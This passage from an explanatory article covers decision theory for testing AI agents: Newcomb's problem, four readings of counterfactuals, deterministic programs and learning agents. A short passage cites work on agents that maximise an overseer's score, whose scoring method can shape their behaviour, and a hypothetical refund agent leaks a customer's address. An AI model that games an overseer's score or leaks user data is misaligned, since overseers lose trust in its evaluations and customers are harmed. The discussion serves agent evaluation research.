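They also show that one-boxing doesn't require this new kind of dependence, because a causal decision theorist who chose a whole policy instead of an act would one-box too. This causal theorist and a functional decision theorist differ when two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Physically changing one copy's policy leaves the other copy unchanged, so the causal theorist defects. The functional decision theorist treats the two copies as one function and cooperates.

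| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Two transparent boxes, both full | Termite letter | Game against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Takes both | Takes both | Refuses | Defects |
| Evidential | Takes one | Takes both | Pays | Cooperates |
| Functional | Takes one | Takes one | Refuses | Cooperates |

None of the three is generally accepted. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment thinks that Newcomb's problem supports the causal theory but some cases devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed support the evidential one, and he proposes a new account to handle both.

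### Advising the agent and evaluating it

A tester doesn't have to settle this dispute, because a tester can intervene before or after the prediction, while the agent has to decide after it. MacDermott and colleagues describe the experiment that would supply the figures for causal decision theory, in which an outsider randomly assigns acts to agents in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. Randomly assigning policies before the prediction would instead measure the effect of the policy.

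A reviewer who wants to know what one act cost should change only the act. In the recorded run, leaving the transparent box behind cost $1,000. A company deciding which agent to use should compare policies, and a one-boxer earns $979,000 more on average than a two-boxer. A causal decision theorist could accept that comparison, because choosing an agent before the prediction affects what goes into the box. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that a causal decision theorist would gladly bind herself to one-box if she could do so before the prediction.

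A tester can easily make one kind of change while intending the other. Suppose the predictor is a language model that reads the agent's system prompt. A tester who adds "always take both boxes" before the predictor reads the prompt has changed the policy the predictor responds to. If the tester instead restores a run from after the prediction and adds the same words, the contents of the box stay the same. In every replay from that later point, two-boxing earns $1,000 more, so a tester who used those replays to pick agents would pick two-boxing agents, which average $11,000.

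The tester's scoring method can also influence the agent. Oesterheld (2019) studies agents that try to maximise a score from an overseer. If the overseer bases the score on an act's expected value, both use a decision theory, the agent to get a high score and the overseer to calculate it. Someone who trains an agent on such scores may therefore unintentionally shape how it behaves in Newcomb's problem.

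### Four readings of "if things had been different"

After choosing where to intervene, a tester must still decide what happens to the evidence. Suppose a reviewer is deciding whether to trust the refund agent with larger payments. The file contains an alert that the agent leaked a customer's address. It also contains a note from a manager: "Assess the agent as if the leak had not happened." The reviewer could interpret this instruction in at least four ways.

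1. **Causal.** Set the leak to "no", disconnect it from its causes, and keep everything else in the file as evidence. The alert now needs another explanation, and perhaps a colleague faked it to discredit the agent. That would cast doubt on the agent's other bad marks too, so it could end up looking better than an agent with a clean file.
2. **Evidential.** Treat "no leak" as a piece of news and disconnect nothing. The reviewer must now also explain away the causes of the leak. If the settings show that the agent was in a mode that publishes addresses, those settings must be wrong.
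3. **Closest world.** Change the evidence as well. The reviewer imagines a similar world with no leak, no alert and no note, and judges the agent on the rest. This requires some measure of which worlds are similar.
4. **Closest model.** Suppose the reviewer watched the agent leak addresses every day for a month. Too much evidence would have to change, so the reviewer instead reasons like someone who had never worked with this agent.

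The manager probably wants the third or fourth reading. Pearl's three steps differ from the first reading, even though both use an intervention. Pearl's steps use the alert to infer the background factors and then recompute the alert, so it disappears along with the leak, but any carelessness that led the agent to leak the address remains.

The readings also give different answers in Newcomb's problem. Take a run in which the agent two-boxed and found the opaque box empty, and ask what it would have won by one-boxing:

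| Reading | Winnings | What the reviewer supposes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | $0 | The box is still empty, and the predictor was wrong |
| Evidential, keeping the empty box as evidence | $0 | The agent is probably a one-boxer that the predictor misjudged |
| Closest world, if a wrong prediction is the bigger departure | $1,000,000 | The predictor was right, and the box was full |
| Closest model, using only the predictor's general accuracy | $990,000 on average | The run was a typical one |

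The first two readings agree about the money but not about what the agent will do next time.

Ordinary language doesn't settle which reading is right. *Two-boxing is irrational* describes a man who insists on eight hours' sleep and says that if he had got up at 6am, he would have gone to bed at 10pm. This sounds true on a backtracking reading, which supposes that the events leading up to the early start were different too. Lewis sets such readings aside when he argues for two-boxing.

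### Agents that could not have done otherwise

A deterministic program that takes one box on a certain input will always take one box on that input. So will a language model that samples its words at random, if the random seed counts as part of the input. "If this program had taken both boxes" therefore describes something that can't happen unless the tester changes something, which they can do in three ways.

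Evaluators can replace the program's output. The program still computes "one box", as does a copy of it inside the predictor, but the test software passes on "both boxes". This measures how the world responds to the act, but doesn't show what kind of agent would choose it.

The tester can edit the agent's program, but is then measuring a different agent. Many programs would take both boxes here but behave differently elsewhere, so the tester should report the exact edit and test the edited program on other inputs. The tester must also say whether the predictor's copy gets the same edit. If it does, the change resembles the one used in functional decision theory.

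Testers can also reason about what else would be true if this very function had a different output on this input, which is impossible. They can't measure this, because it doesn't happen in any run. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians comfortably discuss what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. This is somewhat reassuring, but those mathematicians don't yet know whether the conjecture is false, whereas the tester has already seen the program's output.

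An agent that reasons about itself can run into the same difficulty. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a reasoner that is certain of every logical truth and knows its own source code should already know what it will do. Evidential decision theory then can't evaluate the alternatives, because it would have to condition on events with probability zero.

An agent's program can also make correct prediction impossible. With two transparent boxes, an agent could one-box only when the second box is empty. A predictor that fills that box exactly when it expects one-boxing will always be wrong about this agent. The same kind of loop arises when two agents' approvals depend on each other. MacDermott and colleagues remove the loop by having the predictor forecast part of the policy, namely what the agent would do if it saw a full box.

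### What learning agents do

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study how agents learn by trial and error when the environment responds to their policy. The agents are value-based learners, which estimate the average reward for each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the agent will one-box. One-boxing earns an average of 10p, and two-boxing earns 10p + 5. The average over the whole policy is

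p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

so the best policy is always to one-box, which earns 10. But for any fixed p, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing. If the learner keeps trying both acts and settles on a policy, it must settle on always two-boxing, which earns 5.

Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. If such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act it chooses is at least as good as the alternatives while the agent follows that policy. But some learners never settle. In the Damascus problem, for example, if Death knows only the agent's probabilities, the best policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that always has one favourite act and only occasionally tries the other can't converge to that policy.

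The result for Newcomb's problem depends on whether the predictor forecasts each individual act or knows only the agent's probability of choosing each act. If it forecasts each act with 99% accuracy, including those the learner tries as experiments, one-boxing averages $990,000 in the learner's experience, and the problem becomes an ordinary one in which value-based learners can find the best policy. A tester who saw an agent one-box in this version could not conclude that it would one-box when the predictor knows only the probabilities.

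The proofs cover fairly simple learners. Bell and colleagues leave other training methods, including those that adjust the policy directly, to later work. They suggest that a learner could avoid the problem by estimating the value of whole policies, but they don't know how practical that would be.

Their example of self-driving cars applies to testers as well as learners. Suppose a company randomly assigns each of its cars to drive carefully or aggressively each day, and other drivers can't tell which. The cars crash less on careful days, and their journeys are only slightly longer. The company then has all its cars drive carefully every day. Once other drivers learn this, they cut in front of the cars more often, so journeys get longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment correctly measured the effect of a day's careful driving among drivers who didn't expect it. To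 measure the effect of a careful policy, the company could assign whole cities to one style or the other, and wait long enough for local drivers to notice.
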